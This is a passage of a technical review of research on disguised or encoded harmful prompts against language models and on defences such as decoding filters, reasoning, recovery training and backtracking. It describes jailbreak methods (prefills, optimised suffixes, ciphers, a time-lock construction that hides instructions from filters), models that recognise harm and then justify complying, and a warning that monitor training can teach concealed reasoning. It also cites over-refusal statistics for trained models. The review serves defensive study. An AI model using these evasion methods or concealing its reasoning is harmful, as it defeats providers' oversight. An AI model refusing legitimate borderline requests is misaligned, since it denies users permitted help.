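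Bin Safi tested whether the models could understand the requests by having them choose the right meaning from four similar options and reading the choice from the probabilities of the answer letters. The models wrote no reply, so they had no chance to refuse. Qwen3-4B picked the correct meaning 78.5% of the time but refused only 5% of the same requests. On such a prompt, a late or missing t_cross wouldn't show whether the model had failed to recover the meaning or had recovered it without refusing. The test is also limited because a model that can identify a meaning when asked may not do so while answering normally.

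The studies that separate harmfulness from refusal showed that internal measurements can be more direct, but these measurements need controls too. Park and colleagues compared their margin with an internal direction that distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts. The two moved together as expected in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and attack, though the relationship was strong only in Llama. For two of the three attacks on Qwen, the relationship was the reverse of what was expected.

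Kwon found that a reading of the model's internal state at the start of an answer partly reflects the token at that position. On harmful prompts, the harm reading was 2.80 without a prefill and 0.22 with an affirmative prefill. A prefill introducing a fun fact lowered it further, to −0.82, although the request was just as harmful. If the prompt is encoded, a similar drop might reflect only the words the model writes while decoding it.

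Researchers would also need a model that can read the encoding. Orgad and colleagues found that none of their open models could decode ROT13, a simple cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places. Researchers could instead teach a small model a cipher, as Li and colleagues did, and then record where it refuses harmful and harmless requests written in that cipher. For commercial models, only the provider could easily measure the margin, because doing so requires the scores of all the listed words. When Park and colleagues kept only the 20 highest-scoring tokens at each step, about as many as a commercial service might reveal, nearly all of those words were missing.

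## Recognising the request before the answer begins

The model produces no harmful text if it or a filter recognises and refuses a harmful request before the first token of the answer. An encoded request must be decoded before that point. A filter can check a decoded version, or the model can decode the request in written reasoning before deciding whether to answer. Both approaches need extra computation and still let some requests through.

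### Decoding the request and checking it again

A prompt filter that reads "Tall Elms Absorb" sees a phrase about trees, not a question about tea. *Blind, Not Weak*, from July 2026, tests an obvious remedy, which is to have the model restate the request in plain language and show the restatement to the filter. The study covers models that read images as well as text, because some disguises put the request in a picture. The full procedure, known as recover-and-reguard, works as follows:

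1. If the prompt includes an image, the model transcribes all the text in it and describes anything else in one sentence.
2. The software joins the transcription to the written part of the prompt.
3. The model restates in one or two plain sentences what the combined text is asking for. Its instructions forbid it to answer the request.
4. The filter judges the restatement. If the filter flags it, the user gets a standard refusal.
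5. The filter also judges the combined text from step 2, and a flag there blocks the request too.

If the request passes both checks, the model answers the original prompt. In the tea example, step 3 would produce something like "The user wants to know how to make tea", which an ordinary filter can assess. Step 5 is there because a restatement can lose details that the filter needs.

The team disguised 100 harmful requests in eleven ways, five in text and six in images. They counted a request as answered if any of the eleven versions worked, since an attacker can try them all. With the best filter alone, the average disguise worked 17% of the time, but at least one disguise worked for 66% of the requests.

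These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which answered 89% of the harmful requests and refused 26% of the harmless ones when it had no filter:

| Filter | Harmful requests answered: filter alone | With decoding | With decoding and second check | Harmless requests refused: filter alone | With decoding | With decoding and second check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 77% | 68% | 43% | 48% | 62% | 83% |
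| Qwen3Guard | 75% | 68% | 50% | 49% | 62% | 83% |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 84% | 71% | 63% | 65% | 59% | 85% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66% | 78% | 49% | 29% | 33% | 36% |
| ThinkGuard | 79% | 81% | 58% | 44% | 47% | 62% |

Decoding alone helped three of the filters and made the other two slightly or considerably worse. The second check reduced the number of harmful requests that were answered, whichever filter was used, on both this model and a second one, InternVL3-8B. After correction for multiple comparisons, eight of the ten improvements from the second check were statistically significant, but none of the ten changes from decoding were.

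Much of the benefit came from giving the filter the text in the images. WildGuard, which can't read images, blocked 9% of the harmful image prompts on its own and 92% when it received the transcription. Restating the transcription as a plain request lowered this to about 69%, because the restatement dropped many of the original words. GuardReasoner-VL, which can read images, gained only 17 percentage points from the transcription.

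Encoded text needs no transcription, so any gain from the first check has to come from decoding. With WildGuard, decoding cut the success rate of requests in set-theory notation from 12% to 1%, and of requests in formal logic from 14% to 4%. It didn't help with requests disguised as computer code, which succeeded 45% of the time before decoding and 46% after. The model that did the decoding tended to describe what the program did and leave out the request hidden in it. Llama Guard 3 had blocked 94% of these code prompts in their original form but blocked only 21% of the restatements, which explains why decoding made its overall results worse. The second check largely fixed this by giving Llama Guard 3 the original prompt again.

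The procedure doesn't require an image, so a text-only model could run it starting at step 2. But the study tested only two small image-and-text models, so its success rates may not hold for text-only or larger models.

### The cost on harmless prompts

The harmless requests in the table are borderline prompts, which are acceptable but resemble harmful ones. Refusal rates on everyday prompts would presumably be much lower. But refusing 83% of borderline questions would make a system useless to many people who work on security, medicine or crime.

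None of the 30 combinations of filter, model and procedure kept the share of harmful requests answered at or below 40% while refusing fewer than 70% of the harmless ones. The team also reworded the instructions for transcribing and decoding. One version made WildGuard block 13 percentage points more of the harmful prompts but also 23 points more of the harmless ones, so the filter became stricter without getting better at telling them apart.

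The full procedure improved safety with the smallest trade-off when used with Llama Guard 3, reducing the share of harmful requests answered from 66% to 49% while raising refusals of harmless ones from 29% to 36%. With WildGuard, adding a different defence that paraphrases the prompt several times and votes on the answers lowered the share of harmful requests answered to 30%. But that combination still refused 84% of harmless requests, and the team tested it on only one model.

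Decoding also slows the system, which called the model 2.2 times as often as with a filter alone and took 1.9 times as long. The user waits through most of that time before the answer begins.

### When the decoder cannot read the encoding

The decoding step never recovered a request written in Base64, one of the eleven disguises. This did little harm because the model couldn't follow those requests either, and almost none succeeded. Recover-and-reguard uses the model as its own decoder, so if an encoding is too difficult for it to decode, it normally can't follow the request either.

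An earlier section described an encoding as useful to an attacker when its difficulty is above s, where recognition fails, and no higher than c, where comprehension fails. A model that could restate every request it could follow would raise s to c, leaving no useful encodings. But being able to follow an encoded request evidently doesn't guarantee being able to restate it. Without any defence, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 59% of the code prompts, while its restatements conveyed the original request only 4% of the time.

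A provider might use a smaller decoder to save money, but this would reopen the range for every encoding that the model can read and the decoder can't. The study didn't test this. It tried a decoder ten times larger than the model on nine of the disguises, which did better on images and slightly worse on text. The overall change was not statistically significant.

Block rates are as weak a sign of recognition as refusal rates, because an unreadable prompt can also get blocked for the wrong reason. WildGuard blocked 19% of the Base64 prompts after decoding, although the restatements had not recovered the requests. With the two reworded sets of instructions, it blocked 44% and 7%.

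### Prompts that a weaker filter cannot recognise

Providers generally want prompt filters that are much cheaper to run than the model. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that, under certain assumptions, such a filter cannot always work. Their main argument relies on a time-lock puzzle, which Rivest, Shamir and Wagner introduced in 1996 as a way to send a message that nobody can read until a set amount of computation has passed. The puzzle asks for

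f(n, r) = r^(2^t) mod n

Here n is the product of two secret primes, p and q, r is a random number smaller than n, and "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. The solver starts with r and squares it t times, keeping only the remainder each time. Every squaring needs the result of the one before, so extra processors don't help.

Whoever made the puzzle knows p and q and can take a shortcut:

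e = 2^t mod (p − 1)(q − 1)

f(n, r) = r^e mod n

Suppose p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10. A solver who knows only n = 77 starts with 2, squares it ten times modulo 77 and gets 16. The maker divides 2^10 = 1,024 by 6 × 10 = 60, gets a remainder of 4 and calculates 2^4 = 16. The shortcut saves little work here, but with primes about 300 digits long and a t of one billion, the solver needs a billion squarings and the maker needs a few thousand multiplications.

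Ball and colleagues use the puzzle to hide a harmful instruction inside an ordinary-looking prompt:

1. The attacker encrypts the instruction, using the solution to a puzzle as the key. Until someone solves the puzzle, the puzzle and the encrypted text together look like random digits.
2. A language model that writes harmless prompts normally chooses among likely tokens at random. The attacker uses the digits in place of those random choices. The resulting prompt reads like any other harmless one.
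3. The model under attack can work backwards from the prompt to the digits. It performs the t squarings, decrypts the instruction and follows it.
4. A filter that can perform far fewer than t steps cannot tell this prompt from a harmless one. If it could, it would also be able to tell the encrypted digits from random ones without solving the puzzle, which contradicts the assumption that the puzzle is hard.

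The harm does exist in the prompt, in the sense that enough computation would reveal it, but the filter, unlike the model, doesn't have enough compute to find it.

### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. It also assumes that the filter runs significantly faster than the model. The filter's developers can send prompts to the model and see the answers during training, but once deployed, the filter does not have full access to the model's parameters. There must also be many possible harmless prompts, since otherwise the filter could keep a list of them.

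The most restrictive condition is on the model. Ball and colleagues construct a model that searches its prompts for hidden puzzles and obeys what it finds, and they acknowledge that its behaviour is contrived. They prove that a model exists that no weaker filter can protect, but not that this is true of any model in use.

The main theorem does not cover a filter with as much computation as the model. Ball and colleagues question the point of such a filter, because a provider who trusted it could use it in place of the model. Recover-and-reguard comes closer to this case than most filters, since it has the target model decode the prompt. But it depends on the model restating the request honestly, whereas the theorem treats the model as untrusted, and a model built to obey hidden instructions could also hide them from the filter.

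An attacker can defeat even stronger filters with help from the model. If the two share a secret key, or if the model publishes an encryption key and only the model has the matching decryption key, no filter that runs in polynomial time can recognise the harmful prompts. Polynomial time is the usual theoretical standard for a practical computation. These versions use more ordinary forms of encryption and don't need time-lock puzzles.

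The paper has a separate result for filters that read the answer. It describes a model whose harmful answers are indistinguishable from harmless ones, even to a filter that runs for longer than the model. Here the puzzle is in the answer, and whether the answer is harmful depends on the puzzle's solution. The result therefore concerns answers whose harm is very hard to judge, such as the paper's example of a complex business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. According to the paper, output filters are trivial to construct when harm is easy to determine. If a model decodes a request for weapon instructions and writes them out in plain English, neither theorem rules out a filter that catches them.

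### Whether the assumptions still hold

Repeated squaring is secure only if nobody can find p and q quickly, and a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could. Ball and colleagues point to newer puzzles based on lattice problems, which researchers expect to resist quantum computers, but they discuss these alternatives only in a remark. The construction they describe in detail uses repeated squaring.

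A search found no result from 2026 that weakens these assumptions, and researchers continue to use them. *Quantum Time-Lock Puzzles in the Quantum Random Oracle Model* (2026), from September, discusses several families of assumptions that support time-lock puzzles, including some that are plausibly secure against quantum computers. To show that another problem is hard, *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (2026), from November, assumes that repeated squaring is hard. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), also from November, cites Ball and colleagues' proven barriers as still valid.

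*Physical Time-Lock Puzzles* (2026) points out that the puzzles guarantee a number of steps, not a length of time. A filter on faster hardware would finish sooner. The theorem applies only if the filter cannot perform the steps within its budget.

### Why an existence proof sets no failure rate

The theorem shows that a filter can fail, but not how often a real one does. Estimating the failure rate would require knowing which prompts people send and how a particular model responds to them, and the proof uses neither.

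Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, make this limit explicit for a related result. They consider rules about a model's output that no computer program can always apply correctly, such as a ban on programs that would do damage when run. If the model can produce any text, every filter for such a rule must be wrong about infinitely many outputs. This sets no minimum on the average error, because a filter could be wrong about infinitely many texts and still err less than once in a billion answers if the model hardly ever writes those texts. Amer and colleagues add that the result from Ball and colleagues concerns computing time, because it shows that an efficient filter may not exist even where a perfect but slow one does.

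Ball and colleagues defend the relevance of contrived examples by pointing to computer security. In 2016, an attacker stole more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain through a flaw that had once seemed a theoretical curiosity. The theft is a good reason not to promise that a prompt filter will catch everything, but it doesn't help to estimate how often one will miss a harmful request.

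An attempt to measure a minimum rate gives only weak evidence. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, gave several filters increasing amounts of computation. The share of harmful outputs fell at first, then levelled off above zero for every model and filter. But they identified harmful outputs by keywords, so the remaining outputs could include harmless text that contained those keywords. The levelling off could also reflect the limits of those particular filters.

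An attacker doesn't need a time-lock puzzle if the filter doesn't try to decode the prompt. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reported in August that encrypted instructions had passed the checks on xAI's Grok and Google's Gemini, though Grok's came from a web page rather than the user. For most encodings, detection is limited by how much processing a provider is willing to do on each prompt, not by mathematics.

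### Reasoning as a defence

A model that reasons in writing before it answers already spends extra computation on each prompt, and it can use some of that computation to decode and assess the request. If the user can't see the reasoning, its tokens can be numbered zero or below, like the prompt's tokens. When the model recognises and refuses a request during this hidden reasoning, the timing gap is zero.

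*Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, December 2024) describes a method OpenAI developed to train models to reason about a safety policy before they answer. First, a model receives prompts together with the relevant policy and writes reasoning that applies it, followed by an answer. A second model, which also has the policy, selects the good examples. The developers then remove the policy from the prompts and train the model on the selected examples, so it has to learn to recall the policy without seeing it. Finally, a judge model with access to the policy scores the model's answers, and the developers use those scores to train the model further with reinforcement learning.

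The paper opens with an encoded prompt in which the user asks for help avoiding the police and adds instructions meant to make the model comply. In its reasoning, OpenAI's o1 decodes the request, notes that the user seems to be trying to trick it, considers the policy and decides to refuse. Its answer contains only a short refusal. Haiku, by contrast, did its decoding in the answer.

That single example was chosen to illustrate the method and doesn't show how often o1 recognised encoded requests. A month later, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI published a broader test in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. They let o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer and measured how often various attacks succeeded. In many cases the success rate fell towards zero as the models used more computation, even though the researchers hadn't trained them against those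 attacks.

Extra reasoning helped less when it was unclear whether the policy prohibited a request, because a model can think for a long time and still settle on the more permissive reading. Some attacks also targeted the reasoning itself, for example by getting the model to reason less. Extra reasoning therefore helps mainly when the model applies it to the right question and has a clear rule to follow.

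### Evidence that reasoning can increase the risk

Yang (2026), in *The Cost of Thinking*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion after testing nine models. The clearest evidence comes from Alibaba's Qwen3 models, because users can switch their reasoning on and off while everything else stays the same. Yang tested four sizes with four attacks on a standard set of 520 harmful requests. In 15 of the 16 comparisons, the attack succeeded more often with reasoning on. The results for the largest model, Qwen3-8B, were:

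| Type of attack | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Reasoning on, with a safety opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised text added to the request | 0.8% | 9.2% | 0% |
| Examples of harmful compliance | 0.2% | 3.3% | 0% |
| Automatically evolved scenario | 22.9% | 40.2% | 0% |
| Imitated start of an answer | 0.4% | 2.1% | 0% |

Yang also read samples of the reasoning. Models often wrote that a request was illegal or unethical and then answered it anyway, saying that the purpose was educational. They had recognised the harm before the answer began, but further reasoning let them justify answering. Very long reasoning was common in the successful attacks.

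In the last column, Yang began the model's reasoning for it with a statement that it would first check whether the request was safe. The model continued from there, much as it would continue a prefill. This suggests that the opening of the reasoning matters a great deal, and that a model's tendency to continue can make it safer. The method works only if the model is capable enough to carry out the check. On Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, the evolved scenario succeeded 97.0% of the time with the safety opening and 97.1% without it.

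Other parts of the study are less convincing. Yang tested two DeepSeek models that always reason and compared them with different models that don't. The differences were often very large, but they could be due to safety training rather than reasoning. For the evolved scenario, the paper prints nearly identical Qwen3 results for two separate sets of requests, so the second set may add less evidence than it seems to. None of the four attacks encoded the request, so the study can't show whether the benefit of decoding a request during reasoning outweighs the added risk.

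### Refusals that disappear before the answer

A refusal can also get lost in the last few tokens of the reasoning. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* followed this with a probe that estimates, from a model's internal activity at each token, the probability that it will refuse:

P(refusal) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of numbers that represents the model's activity at that token, w and b are values that the probe learns, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. In several poorly aligned reasoning models, the score rose as the model considered a harmful request and stayed high until the tokens that end the reasoning, where it fell sharply just before the answer. The researchers call this drop a refusal cliff.

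The probe was trained on refused harmful requests and ordinary conversations, so it may partly measure how harmful a topic is rather than whether the model will refuse. The position of the drop could also be misleading, because the closing tokens are nearly the same every time and Kwon's work showed that such readings can depend on the token being read. Two findings make the drop more credible. It appeared with harmful requests but not harmless ones, although both ended with the same closing tokens. Better-aligned models, including Phi-4 and Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop there.

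The researchers also cut the reasoning short and made the model answer at once, which made the drop smaller and increased refusals. When they switched off the 3% of attention heads that most suppressed refusal, attack success fell below 10%. They warn that switching off heads could affect other abilities, and that models can partly compensate for the missing heads.

For a more practical remedy, the team scored training examples by the size of the drop:

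drop = refusal score during the reasoning − refusal score at the end

A request that scores 0.9 during the reasoning and 0.2 at the end has a drop of 0.7. Two DeepSeek models were trained on the 700 examples with the largest drops from a set of about 40,000. On one set of plain harmful requests, this training reduced attack success from 32.0% to 5.0% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 31.2% to 3.0% for the 7-billion-parameter one. Training on all of the roughly 40,000 examples reduced it to 2.5% and 1.0%. The 700 examples produced most of the improvement, which suggests that these models could already recognise the requests and mainly needed to act on that recognition.

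The two critical studies are not fully consistent. Yang found that reasoning made Qwen3 models easier to attack, whereas the other study found little or no refusal cliff in Qwen3-Thinking. Perhaps Yang's attacks led the models to reason their way out of refusing earlier, leaving no refusal to lose at the end of the reasoning.

Whether reasoning helps seems to depend on what developers have trained the model to use it for. OpenAI's models had learned to reason about a safety policy. The DeepSeek models in the cliff study had learned to imitate a stronger model's reasoning, which is a good way to improve at mathematics but doesn't necessarily teach a model to refuse.

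Evidence on newer commercial models is limited. Li and colleagues tested Claude 4 Sonnet with ciphers and showed that a model with reasoning available can still answer encoded requests, but they didn't compare results with reasoning on and off. A search found no 2026 study that makes this comparison for encoded prompts on a current commercial model.

### When the reasoning is visible

Some models show their reasoning to the user, and anyone who runs an open model can read all of it. The first harmful token may then appear in the reasoning, where a later refusal in the answer can't remove it. For these models, measurements of the timing gap should treat visible reasoning as part of the answer. Yang's scoring may have done something similar, since the paper describes a keyword detector being triggered by words in the reasoning. Some of the successful attacks could therefore have produced harmful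 text in the reasoning but a harmless final answer.

Visible reasoning can also help attackers. Kuo, Zhang and colleagues reported in *H-CoT* (2025) that they could weaken models' refusals by using the safety reasoning the models displayed.

A provider can hide a model's reasoning from users and still run a filter over it. The filter can block an encoded request before the answer starts, without a separate decoding step, but only if the model writes out the request in plain language as it reasons. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* warns that training a model against a monitor of its reasoning can encourage it to conceal misbehaviour. If developers penalise a model for writing out harmful requests, it might learn to decode them only in its layers, where a text filter can't read them. OpenAI's deliberative alignment avoided some of the pressure to conceal by not showing the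 reasoning to the judge during reinforcement learning.

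## Training a model to stop partway through an answer

Once an encoded request gets past the filters and an answer begins, the harm depends on how soon the model stops. In the Haiku trace, most of the gap came from the delay in acting, t_s − t_r. Ordinary safety training does little to shorten that delay because it mainly changes how an answer begins. Since 2024, researchers have tried to shorten it by training models on harmful answers that are already under way, which ordinary training leaves out.

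### Recovery examples

The simplest method comes from Qi and colleagues, who had found shallow alignment in Llama and Gemma. They took a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal, cut the answer off after k tokens, and trained the model to continue from there with the refusal. They called these texts safety recovery examples.

Suppose that tea is a forbidden topic, that the request asks how to make it, and that each word is one token. The examples would look like this:

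| k | Start of the answer, supplied | What the model learns to write next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (nothing) | I can't help with that. |
| 3 | Boil some water | I can't help with that. |
| 6 | Boil some water and pour it | I can't help with that. |

The refusal interrupts the sentence without a "However" or even a full stop. Text like this is missing from ordinary training data, and it covers the places where Haiku almost never stopped, such as the middle of a list.

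Training minimises this loss:

loss = α × mean of [−ln p(r | x, h_1, …, h_k)] + (1 − α) × mean of [−ln p(y′ | x′)]

The first term is small when the model gives the refusal a high probability after the first k harmful tokens. Only the refusal's tokens count towards this term, so the model doesn't learn to write the harmful opening. The second term discourages changes to the model's ordinary behaviour. In it, x′ is a harmless instruction and y′ is the answer the model gave before this training. Qi and colleagues set α to 0.2. They set k to zero half the time and otherwise drew it at random from 1 to 100, so the training covered immediate and late refusals.

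They applied this to Llama-2-7B-Chat, a 2023 model that Meta had already trained to refuse, using 256 harmful requests. With five harmful tokens supplied, the share of harmful answers fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, and with 40 tokens it fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. The success rate of attacks that add computer-optimised text to the request also fell, from 65.6% to 19.0% on one set of requests. Since a prefill mainly tests the delay in acting, that delay probably became shorter. But the longest prefill tested was 40 tokens, well within the range the model had practised.

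### Discarding the answer and starting again

A late refusal leaves the harmful opening in place. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) trained models to withdraw that opening by writing a special reset token and then a new reply. Software discards everything up to and including the token, but the earlier text stays in the model's input while it writes the new reply, which can help it produce a safer one.

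The team suspected that a model could judge a partly written answer more easily than it could foresee harm from the prompt. They cited Base64-encoded requests as a case that safety training had failed to cover.

In the first of two training stages, the model learned to follow a harmful opening with the reset token and a safe reply. The team tried random cutoff points in each harmful answer until a filter model, Llama Guard 2, classed the fragment as unsafe, so that the model would learn to reset soon after the answer turned harmful but not before. After this stage alone, Llama-3-8B reset in only 0.2% of its answers to the 1,033 harmful test prompts.

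In the second stage, direct preference optimisation trained the model to prefer a harmful opening followed by a reset and a safe reply over the complete harmful answer. It also trained the model to prefer an uninterrupted safe answer over one that reset and then became harmful. The share of answers containing a reset rose to 49.9%. Only 1.5% of the final replies were unsafe, compared with 5.2% for a model trained on the same data without resets. Llama Guard 2 also scored these results, so any type of harm it misses could be missing from both the training and the test.

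The models faced four attacks they hadn't trained against. These are the results for Llama-3-8B:

| Attack | Success without resets | Success with resets | Answers containing a reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied opening (prefill) | 85.0% | 2.6% | 98.9% |
| Optimised text | 62.5% | 16.5% | 69.0% |
| Optimised text meant to prevent resets | 73.0% | 21.0% | 36.5% |
| Automatically evolved scenario | 84.0% | 37.0% | 84.5% |

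The last row shows that a reset doesn't always end the harm. Only 15.5% of those answers had no reset, but 37.0% were harmful, so in at least 21.5% of cases the model reset and then gave a harmful reply. The reset token marks t_s only if the new reply is safe. A provider could guarantee a safe reply by showing a fixed refusal after every reset, as Zhang and colleagues mention. The evolved scenario could then have succeeded at most 15.5% of the time.

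Starting over is wasteful if only one phrase in a long answer is bad, so *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) trains the model to go back and replace only the bad part. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026), the model names the type of violation and how many tokens to remove, then continues from there. It learns this partly from mistakes in its own answers, whereas recovery examples use harmful text from another source. Partial removal suits an otherwise acceptable answer, but an answer to a disguised request for something dangerous may contain nothing worth keeping.

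### What the user sees after a reset

Backtracking hides harmful text only if the user hasn't received it yet. In the original method, the software returns the answer only after the model has finished, so the user sees just the new reply. If a service streams the answer, the user has already seen the harmful opening by the time the model resets. Anyone running an open model on their own machine could also read the discarded text.

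A service could compromise by displaying each token only after the model has written B more. The number of harmful tokens the user sees before the reset would be

visible harmful tokens = max(0, (t_s − t_h) − B)

If the harm starts at token 12 and the reset comes at token 40, the gap is 28 tokens. A 20-token delay would let 8 harmful tokens through, and a 28-token delay would let none through. Every answer, harmful or not, would start later by the length of the delay. Training that shortens the gap would let the service use a shorter delay.

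### Training on the partial answer that is hardest to abandon

Recovery examples put the harmful text at the beginning of the answer. But Lyu and colleagues had found that a harmful passage partway through a refusal could also set a model off, and they designed a training method to cover that case. It borrows from adversarial training, in which an inner step looks for the input that a model handles worst and an outer step trains the model on it. For each harmful request, the method works as follows:

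1. Choose 32 random positions in a refusal.
2. At each position, cut the refusal off and add the first 50 tokens of a harmful answer.
3. Score the 32 partial answers by how strongly the model favours continuing the harm over refusing.
4. Train the model to write the refusal after the partial answer with the highest score.

The score for a partial answer τ is

Φ(τ) = H(τ) − R(τ)

H is the average log-probability per token of the next part of the harmful answer. R is the same average for the most likely of four standard refusal openings. If H is −0.5 and R is −3.0 at one position, and H is −1.2 and R is −1.0 at another, the scores (H − R) are 2.5 and −0.2. The model therefore trains on the first position, where it is much more likely to continue the harmful answer.

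Lyu and colleagues compared this with two simpler methods on Llama-2-7B-Chat. One trained the model on refusals that start at the first token. The other used recovery examples that always had 50 harmful tokens at the start. The table gives the attack success rate by the length of the harmful text in the test:

| Position of the harmful text | Training | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 75 tokens | 100 tokens |
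|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the answer | Immediate refusals | 75.3% | 80.4% | 81.6% | 84.3% |
| Start of the answer | Recovery examples | 3.8% | 9.0% | 13.2% | 20.9% |
| Start of the answer | Adversarial | 6.5% | 11.0% | 13.5% | 21.2% |
| Inside a refusal | Immediate refusals | 76.6% | 80.4% | 83.6% | 85.8% |
| Inside a refusal | Recovery examples | 18.4% | 22.3% | 27.6% | 34.3% |
| Inside a refusal | Adversarial | 2.7% | 3.4% | 4.8% | 5.9% |

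Adversarial training was much better when the harmful text was inside a refusal and about the same or slightly worse when it came first. The advantage may come from varying the position of the harmful text rather than from searching for the worst case. The adversarial method did both, and the study has no comparison that only varies the position at random.

It is also hard to tell from these figures how quickly the model stopped. Lyu and colleagues again looked for a refusal phrase anywhere in the next 50 tokens, so a model that wrote 40 more harmful tokens before refusing would have counted as safe.

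The researchers describe the method as an initial framework. Finding the worst possible partial answer is intractable, so they use the worst of 32 partial answers instead. They also trained on harmful text of a single length and left varied lengths to later work.

### Whether the failure only moves deeper

Training a model to recover after k tokens might move the weak point to token k + 1. The results above partly support this objection. With 50-token recovery examples, the attack succeeded 9.0% of the time at the trained length and 20.9% at twice that length. The success rate rose more sharply for Llama-3.1-8B, from 4.2% at 50 tokens to 20.6% at 75.

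Even so, the protection extended well past the trained length. At 100 tokens, Llama-2 trained on immediate refusals failed 84.3% of the time, about four times as often as the model trained on recovery examples. Some of the rise in failures with length occurred within the trained range, so a boundary at token 50 can't explain all of it.

Lyu and colleagues argue against making depth the goal. The model trained on recovery examples had learned to stop after 50 harmful tokens, but it still failed 18.4% of the time when only 25 appeared inside a refusal. They think a model needs to be able to stop producing harmful output no matter where in the answer it begins, and that training with a larger k doesn't teach this.

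The worry about token k + 1 is less serious for an encoded prompt than for a prefill, because the model writes every token itself and could stop at any of them. Suppose that a model has the same chance s of stopping at the end of each sentence. The chance that the answer is still going after n sentences is

(1 − s)^n

With s = 0.6, about 1% of answers would get past the fifth sentence. In practice, the chances of stopping at each sentence aren't independent, because the answers that last longest will tend to be those where the model hasn't detected the harm. Training the model to stop sooner may do little for those answers, however far into the answer the training extends.

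### Introducing harder examples in stages

Another approach is to change the order of the training examples. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, start with pairs of safe and unsafe answers that the model finds easy to tell apart and add harder ones later. To estimate the difficulty of a pair, they have the untrained model answer the request and compare its answer with the two in the pair:

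margin = similarity to the safe answer − similarity to the unsafe answer

A high margin means that the model already leans towards the safe answer, so the pair is easy. The method sorts the pairs by margin and divides them into three stages. Within a stage, the share of pairs available at step t of T is close to √(t/T), so about half are available after a quarter of the steps, and the hardest are added gradually.

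The method uses direct preference optimisation, which measures a model's progress against a fixed reference copy. After each stage, the newly trained model becomes the reference for the next stage. The gap between the probabilities of safe and unsafe answers jumped each time the reference changed and ended about 2.5 times as large as with ordinary preference training.

To see how far into an answer the effect reached, Kumar and colleagues measured how much training suppressed each token of 200 unsafe answers:

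suppression = ln p_before(token) − ln p_after(token)

Over positions 20 to 100, the average was 3.3 with ordinary preference training, which makes a token about 27 times less likely, and 9.0 with the staged method, which makes it about 8,100 times less likely. Even ordinary training considerably affected late tokens, more than the theorem about autoregressive consistency would suggest, so alignment is evidently shallower in some models than in others.

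Suppressing one harmful wording doesn't guarantee a refusal, however, since the model can produce another. When the team supplied 20 harmful tokens, the staged method reduced attack success from 41.6% to 29.1% on Llama-3-8B, from 60.0% to 23.5% on Qwen3-8B and from 34.2% to 15.3% on Yi-1.5-9B. The reductions are useful but far smaller than the change in probabilities might suggest. The team didn't test longer prefills, so how often these models would stop at token 100 is unknown.

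### Deciding before the reply

*ShallowDefend* responds to the depth problem by accepting that the opening of an output largely determines the rest, and training the model to decide there whether to help. The model first writes a line on what the user really wants and whether helping could cause harm, then a label, "comply" or "refuse", and then its reply.

The label makes the training reward simple. The developers know whether each training conversation is harmful, so a short rule can check the decision without a judge model:

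reward = 1 if the label is correct and the reply is not empty, otherwise 0

Without the second condition, the model could earn the reward by writing "refuse" and nothing else.

The study tested the method on harmful requests spread over several turns of a conversation. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to use the format, without training it to do so, raised its average share of safe replies from 59.9% to 66.3%, and training raised it to 90.4%. In a version of the method that uses a judge model for the reward, removing the decision line hurt results more than removing the assessment. On attacks written by people, the model without the decision line did worse than one with no added defence.

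The researchers also overwrote the decision to see whether it controlled the reply. When they forced "refuse", even the untrained models always replied safely. When they forced "comply", the untrained models became much less safe, but the trained ones still gave mostly safe replies, so training had affected the reply as well as the decision.

The method is less effective once an answer has begun. When the researchers forced a "refuse" decision and then supplied the start of a harmful reply, every model's protection weakened as the supplied text got longer. The untrained models lost most of theirs within a few tokens. The trained Llama lost its protection gradually, while the trained Qwen3-8B did only slightly better than its untrained version. *ShallowDefend* treats this kind of attack as outside its scope because it assumes that attackers control only the user's messages. That is usually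 true for encoded prompts, but a model that misjudges the request in its assessment would start the answer having already decided to "comply".

### The cost on harmless requests

A model that abandons answers more readily may also abandon harmless ones. *ShallowDefend* has the clearest evidence of this cost. The table gives its results with the rule-based reward on two sets of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, XSTest and XSB:

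| Model | Safe replies under attack | XSTest requests refused | XSB requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 59.9% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 90.4% | 20.4% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 46.1% | 7.2% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 93.4% | 26.4% | 56.8% |

The trained models refused more than half of the XSB requests, though the paper calls the loss of helpfulness modest. Their scores on general knowledge and reasoning tests hardly changed, which suggests that the training made them more cautious without making them less capable.

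On XSTest, the three models trained with the staged method refused between 0% and 1.1% of requests, about the same as after ordinary preference training. These models had started with their safety training removed, so they may have been less prone to over-refusal than a typical chat model. Their scores on a test of general knowledge fell by 0.9 to 3.0 percentage points. Qi and colleagues measured how recovery examples affected general answer quality, and the model's win rate against an older model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. Lyu and colleagues didn't test whether adversarial training makes a model refuse harmless requests.

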